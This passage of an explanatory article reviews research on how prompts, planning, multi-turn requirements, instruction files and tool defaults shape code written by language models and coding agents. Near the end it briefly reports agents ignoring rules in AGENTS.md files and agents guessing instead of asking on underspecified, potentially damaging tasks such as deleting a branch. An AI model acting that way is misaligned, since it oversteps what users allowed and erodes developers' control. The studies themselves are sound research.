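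The weaker models did not get the same benefit from their own plans. When Pan and colleagues had 14 models outline their code in comments before writing it, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate rose from 64.3% to 70.4%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 69.1% to 55.4%. In four further tests, which used a more detailed planning prompt or a separate planning step, the pass rate changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points, and no change was statistically significant.

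Neither team sorted the programs by algorithm, so it is not known how often a plan changed the method. But a plan that specifies an algorithm largely settles the method before the model writes the code. Users therefore benefit more from reading the plan than from just asking for one, because a wrong method is easier to spot in ten lines of English than in a finished program.

### Functions written separately

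In ordinary generation, a model writes the second function of a program with the first one in view. In *DecompRL*, by Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), the model has no such view, and the probability of a plan D with its functions I₁ to Iₙ is

P(D, I₁, …, Iₙ) = P(D) × P(I₁ | D) × … × P(Iₙ | D)

Here D is a list of functions, each with a name, parameters and a short description. The model writes each function from D without seeing the code of the others. If one function returns a list and another expects a single number, no later step can fix the mismatch, so every such detail in D has to be right.

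When a program is split into functions, different versions of each function are interchangeable. With eight versions of each of six functions, a script can assemble 8⁶ = 262,144 programs from 48 pieces of generated code and test any number of them. The basic procedure comes from Parsel, a 2023 system. FunCoder, from 2024, lets a model split a function into smaller ones as it goes, and chooses between several versions of each by comparing how they behave.

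An invented example shows both the strength and the limit of the approach. Suppose a split into three functions is sound with probability 0.6, and the model writes each function correctly with probability 0.8. If it writes every function k times and the tests can identify a working combination, then

P(success) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ)³

With one version of each function, this is 0.6 × 0.512, or about 31%. With eight versions, it is almost exactly 60%. More versions cannot raise it above 60%, because the split is unsound in the other 40% of cases, and those cases need a new split.

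Decugis and colleagues did not expect the method to help with a single attempt. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, first to split problems and then to implement the functions, and compared it with the same model after standard reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems that each solved for a given amount of generated text:

| Tokens per problem | Standard training | Separate functions |
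|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

Writing functions separately overtook the standard method only at around 50,000 tokens per problem. The final four-point lead amounts to about 11 problems, and it depends on having tests that can be used to identify the right program among thousands of candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot for one function at a time and joins the answers by hand is worst off, because they have the disadvantage of writing functions separately without the benefit of recombining many versions. Pasting the finished functions into each new request avoids much of that disadvantage.

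Deciding how finely to split a task is also hard. During training, the splitting model learned to use fewer functions, yet models that made more functions gained more when they had a large budget. *MoT* (2025), short for Modularization-of-Thought, warns that excessive splitting leads to redundant code, more coordination between parts and unnecessary function calls. Its planning method limits a plan to three levels and lets the model write simple steps directly in the main function. In the digit-sum problem, for example, a separate `digit_sum` function would be called a million times if the program checked every number, and each call in Python takes noticeable time.

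### Requirements that arrive one at a time

A conversation divides a task differently, because the model often writes code before it knows everything the program must do. Suppose someone asks for the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, then adds that only numbers with a digit sum of 30 count, and then mentions that the list has a million entries. The easiest way to handle the second message is to filter the list and keep the old code, so the program already sums every number's digits when the model learns how long the list is.

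Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *SR-Eval* to test models on requirements that grow step by step. It has 443 Python and Java tasks with two to five turns each, and every turn has its own tests. The first turn sets out a core requirement, and later turns add features, cover unusual inputs or change the design. On tasks that consisted of a single function or class, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest completion rate of the 11 models, but it passed the tests of every turn on only 20.4% of the Python tasks and 22.7% of the Java ones.

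To measure the effect of earlier code, the researchers repeated the test with correct code from the previous turns in place of the model's own. In the third turn of the Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder's pass rate rose from 47.2% to 66.2%. This 19-point gain is too large to be noise, because in the first turn, where there is no earlier code to replace, the model's two runs differed by only 2.1 points, though those of DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning differed by 5.6.

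Errors carried over from earlier turns explain only part of the low scores. Most models failed around half of the Python tasks in the first turn, and even when given correct code for the earlier turns, none completed more than 27.5% of them. Language models wrote the requirements and the tests, so some tests may check details that the requirements leave open, though three developers rated the tests highly. The researchers report no separate score for a single request that contains every requirement, so the low scores don't show how much dividing a task into turns hurts performance.

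The benchmark compares three ways of continuing a conversation. The model receives the whole history, only the latest code and the new request, or all the requests so far without any earlier code, in which case it has to rewrite the program each time. On the Python functions, Qwen3-Coder passed 51% to 52% of turns with each method, but it used about 4,000 tokens per task with the full history and 2,000 without earlier code. On 40 Java tasks inside existing projects, it completed 13 (32.5%) with only the latest code, six (15%) with the full history and none with the requests alone. These counts are small, so the result is suggestive at most.

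Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the cost of the division itself. They cut complete instructions into small pieces, beginning with the general aim. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The Python tasks came from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and each model attempted each task ten times in each form. These are the pass rates on the Python tasks:

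| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in a list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Average of 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Rewording the instruction as a list lowered scores by 6.5 points on average, and spreading the same pieces over several turns lowered them by another 15. The second drop occurred even though the conversations had an advantage, since a model could attempt an answer in any turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

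Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to early guesses. In conversations about code and mathematics, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because some problems may lead models to answer early and also be harder to get right. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that writes a program early has to fill the gaps with assumptions that later requests contradict.

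Correct programs from the conversations were also 27% longer, averaging 850 characters against 668 for correct programs written from a complete instruction. The model solved fewer problems in the conversations, and probably the easier ones, so its programs there should have been shorter, if anything. The extra length may be code left over from earlier guesses that the model patched and never removed.

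The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recover better. The simulated user was also less helpful than many real ones, since it held back every detail for a later turn. Still, the comparison supports collecting the requirements in one message and starting a new conversation when they have changed several times. This removes the old code and the assumptions in it.

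A model's first guess can be wrong and still fit every example the model has been given. In an earlier experiment, *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) described functions only through examples of inputs and outputs. In the paper's illustration, the function should check whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the other two. The first examples give true for (1, 2, 3) and false for (10, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3). A program that checks whether the numbers are increasing also passes all three.

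When a program was wrong, the software added examples that exposed the mistake and asked the model to try again. The vast majority of successes, over 95% in some cases, came in the first round. Later rounds included only functions the model had already got wrong, so a lower success rate there is expected. The models were also mostly small and old, such as Llama 2 7B. Still, the result agrees with the later experiments, in which models also made poor use of late corrections.

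### Keeping code short in later turns

A working program tends to grow when a user asks for improvements. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) tested whether instructions about style can limit this growth. In each of 160 two-turn sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python tool that checks data files and computes statistics. The second request was always to improve the code's readability, maintainability and error handling.

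The sessions differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. It was empty, contained a demand for the minimum code that works, contained two short example functions, or contained both the demand and the examples:

| System prompt | Tokens in turn 1 | Added in turn 2 | Growth | Functions in turn 1 | Added in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
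| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The instructions more than halved the length of the first program, while the examples shortened it by a fifth. The model also wrote more functions with the examples than with the empty prompt, perhaps because the examples were small functions it could imitate.

Bohr concludes that instructions, unlike examples, keep code compact in later turns, because programs written under instructions gained fewer tokens in the second turn. Relative to their length, however, those programs grew the most. The data fit a simpler explanation, that a generic request for improvement adds code to any program but adds less to a small one. Programs that started short stayed shorter. After both turns, the program written with instructions and examples had about 885 tokens, compared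 with 2,826 for the one with an empty system prompt.

The experiment could not fully measure the drawbacks of short code. The instructions told the model to leave out defensive code unless the task required it, and the only functional test was one well-formed file with five rows. Of 320 programs, 317 passed, but a tool for checking data files is mostly useful when the files are damaged. The study also covered only one model, one task and one follow-up request, so it can't show how dozens of such requests would affect a whole codebase.

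## From a one-line request to an application

A request for a function leaves the model to choose a method. A request for an application also leaves it to choose the technologies, the features and the appearance, and the person asking may not know that some of these choices exist.

The shortest request for a to-do app settles almost nothing:

```
Make me a to-do app.
```

A user with some technical knowledge might name the tools:

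```
Make a to-do app with React and Tailwind CSS.
Keep the tasks in SQLite, behind a small FastAPI server.
```

React is a JavaScript library for building interfaces, Tailwind is a set of ready-made styles, SQLite is a database that fits in one file, and FastAPI is a Python library for writing servers. Another user might name no tools and describe the app's purpose:

```
Make a to-do app for a family of four who share one list on their phones.
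Everyone picks their own name. There are no passwords, because the app
only runs on our home network.
A task has a text, an optional due date and the person who will do it.
Finished tasks move to the bottom and disappear after a week.
```

The app is done when
- a task added on one phone appears on the others within five seconds,
- all tasks are still there after the server restarts,
- an empty task produces an error message,
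- every button works on a screen 375 pixels wide.
```

The table lists who makes each decision under these prompts:

| Decision | One line | Technologies named | Users, features and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, phone app or desktop program | Model | User | Model, but it must run on phones |
| Language and framework | Model | User | Model |
| Where the app keeps its tasks | Model | User | Model, but all phones must share them |
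| Who can see and change the list | Model | Model | User |
| What a task contains | Model | Model | User |
| What happens to finished tasks | Model | Model | User |
| What happens when two people edit the same task | Model | Model | Model |
| Fonts, colours and layout | Model | Model, using Tailwind's styles | Model, but small screens must work |
| Tests and structure of the code | Model | Model | Model |

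Naming technologies in a prompt can give the model new decisions to make. A server answers any device that can reach it, so the model has to decide whether the app needs a login. That question hardly arises for a single page that keeps its tasks in one person's browser.

The prompt for the family doesn't name any technology, but its conditions exclude several. Data in browser storage stays on one phone, so it can't meet the five-second condition. Keeping the tasks only in the server's memory fails the restart condition. The conditions still permit a simple solution, since a page that checks the server for changes every three seconds is fast enough.

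Small uncertainties add up over a whole application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app involves 20 independent decisions and the model has a 95% chance of making each one the way the user wants. All 20 will match what the user wants in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). If a longer prompt settles 12 of them and the model follows it, the figure rises to about 66% (0.95⁸).

Text that has nothing to do with to-do lists can also change the features of a to-do app. In Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), Claude was asked for a task manager and built a working but minimal app. Claude normally writes such apps as a single HTML file, because the chat window can display only one. With extra instructions for using several files and a library of ready-made interface parts, the same request produced a form with a category and a due date for each task. Anthropic showed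 one app of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### The same app in different people's words

The persona tasks in Paleyes and colleagues' study show how the person asking might affect these decisions. The researchers described four people: a junior software engineer, an experienced principal engineer, an astrophysicist who writes research code, and an English teacher who has never programmed. A language model played each of them and rewrote three short requests in that person's words, adding any details the person would find relevant. The requests were for a calculator, a database for an online bike shop, and code that generates accounting reports.

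The model wrote five versions for each person and task. The researchers picked one of each five at random and entered it into ChatGPT and Claude, producing 24 results. They then read the code and described the differences.

For the calculator, ChatGPT gave the junior engineer a couple of Python classes with tests. It gave the principal engineer a web application built with Flask, a Python library for websites. The principal engineer's prompts stressed large datasets and cloud hosting, while the junior engineer's prompts mostly described inputs and implementation. Claude gave the teacher a calculator made of simple loops and conditions, and it gave the engineers classes or whole applications.

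In the bike-shop example, the table of users had a password field for both engineers but not for the teacher or the astrophysicist. Either version could be right, because a shop needs to store something to check passwords against only if its customers log in. The short request did not specify whether they would, and the model chose differently depending on who seemed to be asking.

The accounting task produced the largest difference. The teacher's prompt asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", and ChatGPT wrote no code. Instead, it explained how to send it the figures so that it could prepare the reports itself. That is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but a user who wanted a program would have to ask again.

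These comparisons suggest what may happen but don't measure it. A language model invented the users' words, each person had only one prompt per task, and nobody scored the code. The same researchers had found that even an unaltered prompt for an open-ended task gives noticeably different programs from one run to the next, so another run might have put the password field elsewhere. The personas also added requirements such as cloud hosting, so some of the differences come from changes to what the program had to do, not from tone or vocabulary.

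### Who gets a better app

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, studied 100 students in Zurich who had taken an introductory computer science course. Vibe coding means building software through prompts without looking at the code. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

Each student explored a sample application, then prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to copy or extend it. The students could see the running app but not its code. The researchers gave them no written description, because students could have pasted it into the prompt. One of the researchers graded the results feature by feature without knowing whose they were, ignoring colours and other styling. The average score was 0.45 out of 1.

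The students also wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert, and took tests of computer science and general reasoning. The table gives the correlation of each score with the quality of the apps:

| Skill | Correlation | After adjusting for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19, not significant |

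Computer science and writing together accounted for about 21% of the variation between students, and computer science on its own contributed about twice as much as writing did. The rest came from other things, including chance in what the model wrote.

Students' skill probably affects their apps through the prompts they write. An outside expert graded each student's prompts for clarity and organisation, and these grades had a correlation of 0.48 with app quality. Prompt quality statistically accounted for about half of the link between essay writing and app quality. The expert did not see the apps but read every student's full series of prompts. A series full of bug complaints may look less organised and also show the expert that the app was going badly, which would inflate the correlation.

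Thorgeirsson and colleagues expected writing to matter most for an app without a familiar purpose. A label such as "meal planner" suggests features to a model, so they built one sample app whose labels revealed no purpose, and students had to describe the app piece by piece. The correlation with writing was 0.24 for this app, 0.25 for adding features to a familiar kind of app, and 0.15 for copying a familiar kind of app. These results don't support the expectation, though a study of 100 students could have missed a moderate difference.

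Students who used language models more frequently tended to build slightly worse apps (a correlation of −0.26). They also tended to write weaker essays, which may partly explain the result. Practice with chatbots did not make up for weakness in other skills.

A smaller study, *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), observed students building a web app in Replit, a service that creates apps from prompts. Advanced software engineering students were much more likely than beginners to mention relevant features and the existing code in their prompts, a difference that may come from their computer science training. This agrees with the earlier evidence that missing information hurts a prompt more than clumsy wording. Someone who has designed software before is also more likely to know that there is a decision to make about, for example, simultaneous edits.

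### Libraries and services nobody named

Few people who ask for an app specify every library and service it should use. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested how Anthropic's coding agent responds to requests such as "add user authentication" or "how do i deploy this?". They prepared four small projects and wrote five phrasings of a request for each of 20 tool categories. Three Claude models answered each applicable prompt three times, starting from a clean copy of the project. Ong and Vikati could identify one main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

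Claude Code had some very strong defaults. It picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of cases, and Stripe for payments in 91%. It wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product in 12% of all choices, and in 69% of those about feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users.

The project that the agent was working in often decided the choice:

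| Need | Next.js project | Python project | React project without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Railway, 82% | Vercel, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 90% | PostgreSQL, 77% | Supabase, 70% |
| Login | NextAuth.js, 91% | Own code, 100% | Own code, 44% |
| Testing | Vitest, 61% | pytest, 100% | Vitest, 80% |

Next.js is a framework for building websites with React. The same request for a login can lead a model to use a popular library in one project and write its own security code in another. Some matches are less informative, since a project that already uses FastAPI will naturally keep using it.

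Rephrasing mattered less. On average, 76% of the phrasings in a category led to the same top tool. Ong and Vikati conclude that context matters more than phrasing, but they had no baseline for how much the top tool varies by chance. When they repeated an identical prompt three times, all three answers agreed in 73% of cases and two agreed in 25%. A random pair of answers therefore agreed about 81% of the time (0.73 + 0.25 × ⅓), compared with the 76% agreement across phrasings. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a top tool can summarise several answers, but chance could account for much of the apparent effect of wording.

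The categories differ, however:

| Category | Phrasings that gave the same top tool | Identical prompts on which all three runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | 5 of 5 | 93% |
| Login | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| Package manager | 3 of 5 | 93% |
| Live updates | 2 of 5 at most | 40% |

The agent's choices for live updates seem sensitive to wording, but they also kept changing when the wording stayed the same. The best evidence that phrasing has a real effect is the choice of package manager, the program that installs a project's libraries. Repeated runs nearly always agreed, yet two of the five phrasings led to a different tool. In both the Next.js and the React projects, each of the three models picked pnpm in exactly 60% of its answers, as would happen if three phrasings always led to pnpm and two never did. Ong and Vikati's text nevertheless lists package managers among the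 categories that rephrasing affects least.

The model version could matter more than either wording or chance. When choosing a library to connect a Next.js project to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 79% of cases and Drizzle in the rest, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. Each figure comes from at most 15 answers, but the drop in Prisma's share from 79% to zero is too large to be chance. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to newer training data. A user who gives the same prompt to a newer model may therefore get different technologies.

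Ong argues in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that the system, not the prompt, determines the choice of stack, and lists training data, the environment, vendors' influence and user settings as causes. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "prompt", which in the wider sense includes the project's files and the user's settings.

The agent asked a clarifying question instead of naming a tool in 136 of the 2,430 responses, or about 6%. It did so most often for feature flags and background jobs, where the right answer depends on the expected scale. Ong and Vikati used Claude Code itself to read the remaining responses and extract the choice where one could be identified. The study covers only JavaScript and Python projects and cannot show whether a frequent choice is a good one.

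Agents that work on existing software seem to be more conservative about adding dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) looked at code changes that agents proposed to real projects. The agents followed each programming language's norms in choosing libraries, such as React for interfaces in TypeScript and NumPy for data work in Python. The new libraries they added were mostly for testing and development, less often for the features themselves.

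### Why so many pages look alike

Of the decisions left open in the to-do table, users notice appearance first. According to Anthropic, a language model asked for a landing page without further guidance will almost always use the Inter font, a purple gradient on a white background, and little animation. Anthropic gives the usual explanation for defaults, that safe designs dominate the web pages in the training data, but presents no experiment that tests it for web design.

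*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that generated web pages tend towards one look and structure. The researchers gave models fixed content with either a plain request or a structured description of the page. They measured variety with the Vendi score and with a test in which a judge repeatedly removed the page that looked least like the others in a mixed pool. The structured descriptions increased variety for every model tested, though the gain was smaller for Kimi K2.6 than for GPT 5.5.

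The choice of libraries probably adds to the effect. Claude Code picked Tailwind in 68% of Ong and Vikati's questions about styling, and shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made interface parts, in 90% of their questions about components. Apps that start from the same parts will resemble each other unless someone changes them. Shin, Lee and colleagues point out in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) that frameworks such as Bootstrap and Tailwind had already made websites more alike before generative AI. But someone who prompts for a website, unlike a team that chooses a framework itself, may not realize that a framework limited the design.

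Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 articles, blog posts and discussions about vibe coding, and one of the researchers tried six popular tools for a week. They found that a user can influence the design at two points, in the first prompt and in feedback on the result. In between, the model turns a vague idea into a concrete layout, palette and text, usually without asking the user. Of the six tools, only Replit requested more details when a prompt was too short. ChatGPT Canvas and v0 produced the page before describing it.

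Shin and colleagues' main example is a request for a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a minimalist page with a lot of empty space, along with an explanation that attributed the style to Japanese preferences. They cite research that Japanese web design tends to pack in more information. The user got a default design with a false reason for it, which makes the default harder to question.

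One paper proposes "productive friction", meaning that a tool should pause and make the user choose before it writes code. For a café in São Paulo, it could show several visual styles based on the city instead of defaulting to the muted minimalism of fashionable coffee shops. The tool would have to be designed to ask such questions. If it asked only when its own attempts differed, it would not ask here, because all its attempts would be minimalist. The proposal is untested, and the paper reviews risks without measuring how often they occur. Some users would rather accept a generic page than answer questions about style.

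### What "avoid" rules do to a design

Anthropic's remedy was a set of instructions about 400 tokens long. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) presents them with pairs of pages made from the same request. The instructions tell Claude to avoid predictable layouts, purple gradients on white, and fonts such as Inter, Roboto and Arial. They also suggest alternatives, such as one dominant colour with sharp accents.

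Pages made with the instructions look more distinctive, but Claude then tended to settle on other common choices, particularly the font Space Grotesk. Rajasekaran's instructions therefore include a warning that Claude still converges on Space Grotesk and must avoid it too.

The formula for the effect of a ban predicts this kind of drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses Inter on 60% of pages, system fonts on 15%, Roboto on 10%, Space Grotesk on 6%, and all other fonts together on 9%. Banning Inter, system fonts and Roboto raises Space Grotesk's share to 6 / 15, or 40%. The new pages differ from the old ones but again resemble one another.

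The prompt may have contributed to the problem. Anthropic also published a shorter set of rules about fonts alone, which bans Inter and Roboto and lists Space Grotesk among the good alternatives, so a page in Space Grotesk follows those rules. Neither publication counts how often each font appeared, so the effects of the ban and the suggestion can't be separated.

Colours show the same pattern. The instructions in *WebViSE* (2026), a system for generating websites, warn against replacing an unwanted dark or neon design with beige, cream or another "safe" palette. Unless the request or its subject calls for particular colours, they tell the model to describe what each colour must do, such as provide contrast, without specifying a palette.

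A positive rule avoids this drift but makes designs uniform in a different way. Anthropic's example is a rule to always design in the style of a fantasy role-playing game, with parchment textures and ornate borders. Every page then has the same recognisable style, which suits a company that wants its pages to match. A user who wants ten different designs needs either ten different descriptions or a request that shows the model its earlier designs and asks for a new one. The second method worked best for algorithms in Jangra and Muresan's experiments.

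Different models also tend to make different design choices. In the examples from *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of website-building agents, GPT-4.1 tended to use textured or patterned backgrounds, while Qwen3.6-Plus added more detailed images. These impressions come from selected examples, but they suggest that a list of design choices to avoid may not suit another model if it was written for Claude.

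### One prompt, several tools

In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) gave the same prompt to Lovable, v0 and Replit, three times each and without any corrections, to separate the effect of the tool from that of the wording. The prompt described an app that lets visitors to a nature park report wildlife sightings and safety problems on a map and subscribe to news about particular animals. Da Mota then analysed the nine projects with SonarQube, which checks code for signs of poor maintainability, bugs and security problems.

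| Tool | Lines of code | Issues per project | Estimated repair time per project, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 5,603–5,781 | 59, 164, 167 | 215, 1,774, 1,782 |
| v0 | 8,790–9,515 | 77, 85, 92 | 283, 284, 374 |
| Replit | 15,736–16,827 | 140, 146, 177 | 520, 536, 632 |

The size of the app depended almost entirely on the tool. Projects from the same tool differed by at most 8% in length, while Replit's were nearly three times as long as Lovable's. About 60% of Replit's lines were duplicates, compared with at most 7% for v0 and none for Lovable. The framework also depended on the tool, since v0 built every project with Next.js and Lovable started every project from its own template for a different framework.

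Code quality distinguishes the tools less reliably. Two of Lovable's projects had by far the longest estimated repair times, mainly because they called functions that their libraries had marked as outdated. The third had the shortest of all nine projects. Someone who ran each tool once could have ranked Lovable first or last. Lovable used two dated versions of its template during the study, which might explain the outlier.

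SonarQube's estimates are also rough, and da Mota cites a study in which developers fixed only 13% of the issues the tool reported. The experiment used the services' free versions and did not test whether the apps worked, so the extra code in Replit's projects could include features that the others lacked.

Amplifying's *Dots vs. Muse for Developers* (2026) also shows that the tool can change the result when the wording stays the same. Given one app prompt, OpenAI's personal agent Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites and Cloudflare, a hosting company. Meta's agent Muse ran its apps on local servers and tried to open a connection to them from the internet. Depending on the agent, a prompt that doesn't mention publishing can therefore produce a public website or a program that stops running when a computer shuts down.

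None of these comparisons also varied the prompt's wording, so they can't show whether a detailed prompt would make the tools' results more alike. It should for anything the prompt specifies. For example, the condition "the app stays online when my laptop is off" would rule out a local server for both agents. A detailed prompt would do little about duplicated code or outdated functions, which few users think to mention.

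### Asking for "quality" without saying what it is

The difference between a wish and a condition also matters after the first version of an app is finished. *The highest quality codebase* (Gricha, December 2025) describes what happened when Claude Code was told again and again to improve the quality of a codebase. Critics on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, blamed the vague prompt. One commenter wrote that Claude often finds the cause of a specific error faster than a person, but that when asked an open question about what to improve, it rarely suggests more than a linter would (a linter is a program that flags common style problems).

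The criticism is plausible. "Improve the quality" contains no condition that an app can meet, so an agent that receives it for the fiftieth time has to find something else to change. The code may just grow, as it did in Woolf's and Bohr's experiments. But neither the post nor the comments compare the vague instruction with a precise one on the same code. An agent might also overdo a precise goal, for example by writing hundreds of trivial tests to reach a test coverage target.

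Anthropic's guide for Claude Code, *best practices*, recommends precise instructions because they need fewer corrections later. It also says vague prompts are useful for exploring, such as asking what Claude would improve in a file. The difference is whether the agent responds with suggestions or with changes. For the family's to-do app, a user could first ask what might go wrong when two people edit the same task, then request one change, that the app keep both versions and ask which one is right if two phones change a task at the same moment.

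## Controlling the choice in coding assistants

Much of a coding assistant's prompt is written before the user types a request. The assistant's maker writes the system prompt, which describes the product and how the model should work in it. The project's developers may add an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the assistant loads at the start of every session. The maker and the developers can also write skills, which are instructions for one kind of work, such as code review. The model loads a skill only when it needs it.

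### Instruction files and skills

A line in an instruction file is in the prompt for every task in the project, including tasks its author never considered. Suppose a team writes "memory is scarce" in the file because one module runs on a small device. The line will also be in the prompt when someone requests a rate limiter for the company's server. In Narula and colleagues' experiment, most programs written for the rate limiter task with a memory cue in the prompt failed their tests. Putting the line in a skill for the small-device module would keep it out of most other prompts.

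To find out whether instruction files help agents, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, had Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code fix bugs and add features in real Python projects. For 300 tasks from well-known projects without such files, each agent generated one with its maker's recommended command. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added their own. The table compares agents with and without a file, averaged over four models:

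| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the agent | 300, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by the agent | 138, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Provided by the developers | 138, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so the study could have missed a real gain of a few points. Adding a file to the prompt raised the cost because agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and wrote more reasoning. Most generated files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

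The agents generally followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap must come from the projects themselves, because a project whose file mentions uv also uses it.

The evidence on how AGENTS.md files affect running time and token use is mixed. Lulla and colleagues found that agents with such a file finished 28.6% faster and used 16.6% fewer tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) objects that this work did not control for how the file's text reached the model.

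In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked individual instructions against the changes that agents made in 268 real projects. A language model extracted 14,902 instructions from the projects' files. Many could not be checked this way, since an instruction such as "run the linter" leaves no trace in the code. The researchers obtained scripts to check 4,123 instructions, 2,053 of which applied to at least one change.

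Agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant changes on average, but the median was 100%. This means that for at least half of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant change, and average compliance with the rest was at most 19.6%, since (59.8 − 50) / 50 = 0.196. An agent that ignores a rule once will therefore probably ignore it again.

The 59.8% is only a rough figure. The researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that 71.3% correctly checked their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Other scripts approved changes unrelated to the rule, which makes compliance look too high. The researchers also did not compare the results with those of agents that lacked the file, so the agents may have followed some of the instructions without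 it.

The length and layout of a configuration file seem to have little effect on whether a coding agent follows it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the agent had to add a simple annotation to every function it wrote. The sessions varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, whether the text was split over several files, and whether it contained contradictions. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance, which varied with the task and over the course of a session. The annotation was an easy rule, however, and a long or contradictory file might have more effect on compliance with a harder one.

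### What to leave out

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This rule was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it.

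The new rule gives the existing project more influence over what the model writes. This is convenient when the project is well kept, but the model may also copy slow or unsafe methods from the existing code.

Anthropic also found contradictions between its system prompt, its skills and its employees' requests. A single request could include instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more thinking to do so. This is compatible with the study of 1,650 sessions, which measured compliance but not effort.

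The company recommends a short CLAUDE.md file that says briefly what the project is for and concentrates on traps in the code. Gloaguen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments and advise developers to include only what agents need and cannot find in the project's other documentation. An illustrative file for a web shop might contain these lines:

```
Order history can reach 5 million rows, so reports must read it row by row.
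All shared types are in types.py and nowhere else.
Run the tests with: uv run pytest
```

The first line rules out programs that load the whole history into memory. It also gives the model the size of the data, which people often leave out of requests and which the model could not infer from the code.

Neither result shows how instruction files affect the choice of algorithm. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the tests passed and left the efficiency and security of the code to later work. Anthropic doesn't describe its coding evaluations, but if they also rely on tests, removing most of a system prompt could change the algorithms in many programs without changing the score.

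### Specifications, plans and questions

The user can supply the missing facts in the request itself. Anthropic now recommends writing specifications as code where possible, such as a detailed test suite, a function from another project that Claude should port, or an HTML mock-up of a page. A test suite leaves less room for interpretation than a description, but it still leaves the method open unless it includes large inputs.

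Many assistants also have a plan mode, in which the model proposes its steps so a person can reject a poor method before the model edits anything.

An assistant could also ask when something is missing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents do this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each task is modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The researchers wrote one complete instruction per task and derived 31 others by varying how clearly it stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the object (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gave 2,208 prompts in all.

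These two instructions illustrate the extremes of precision:

```
Delete the branch temp/login-test in the repository webshop.
Delete the old one.
```

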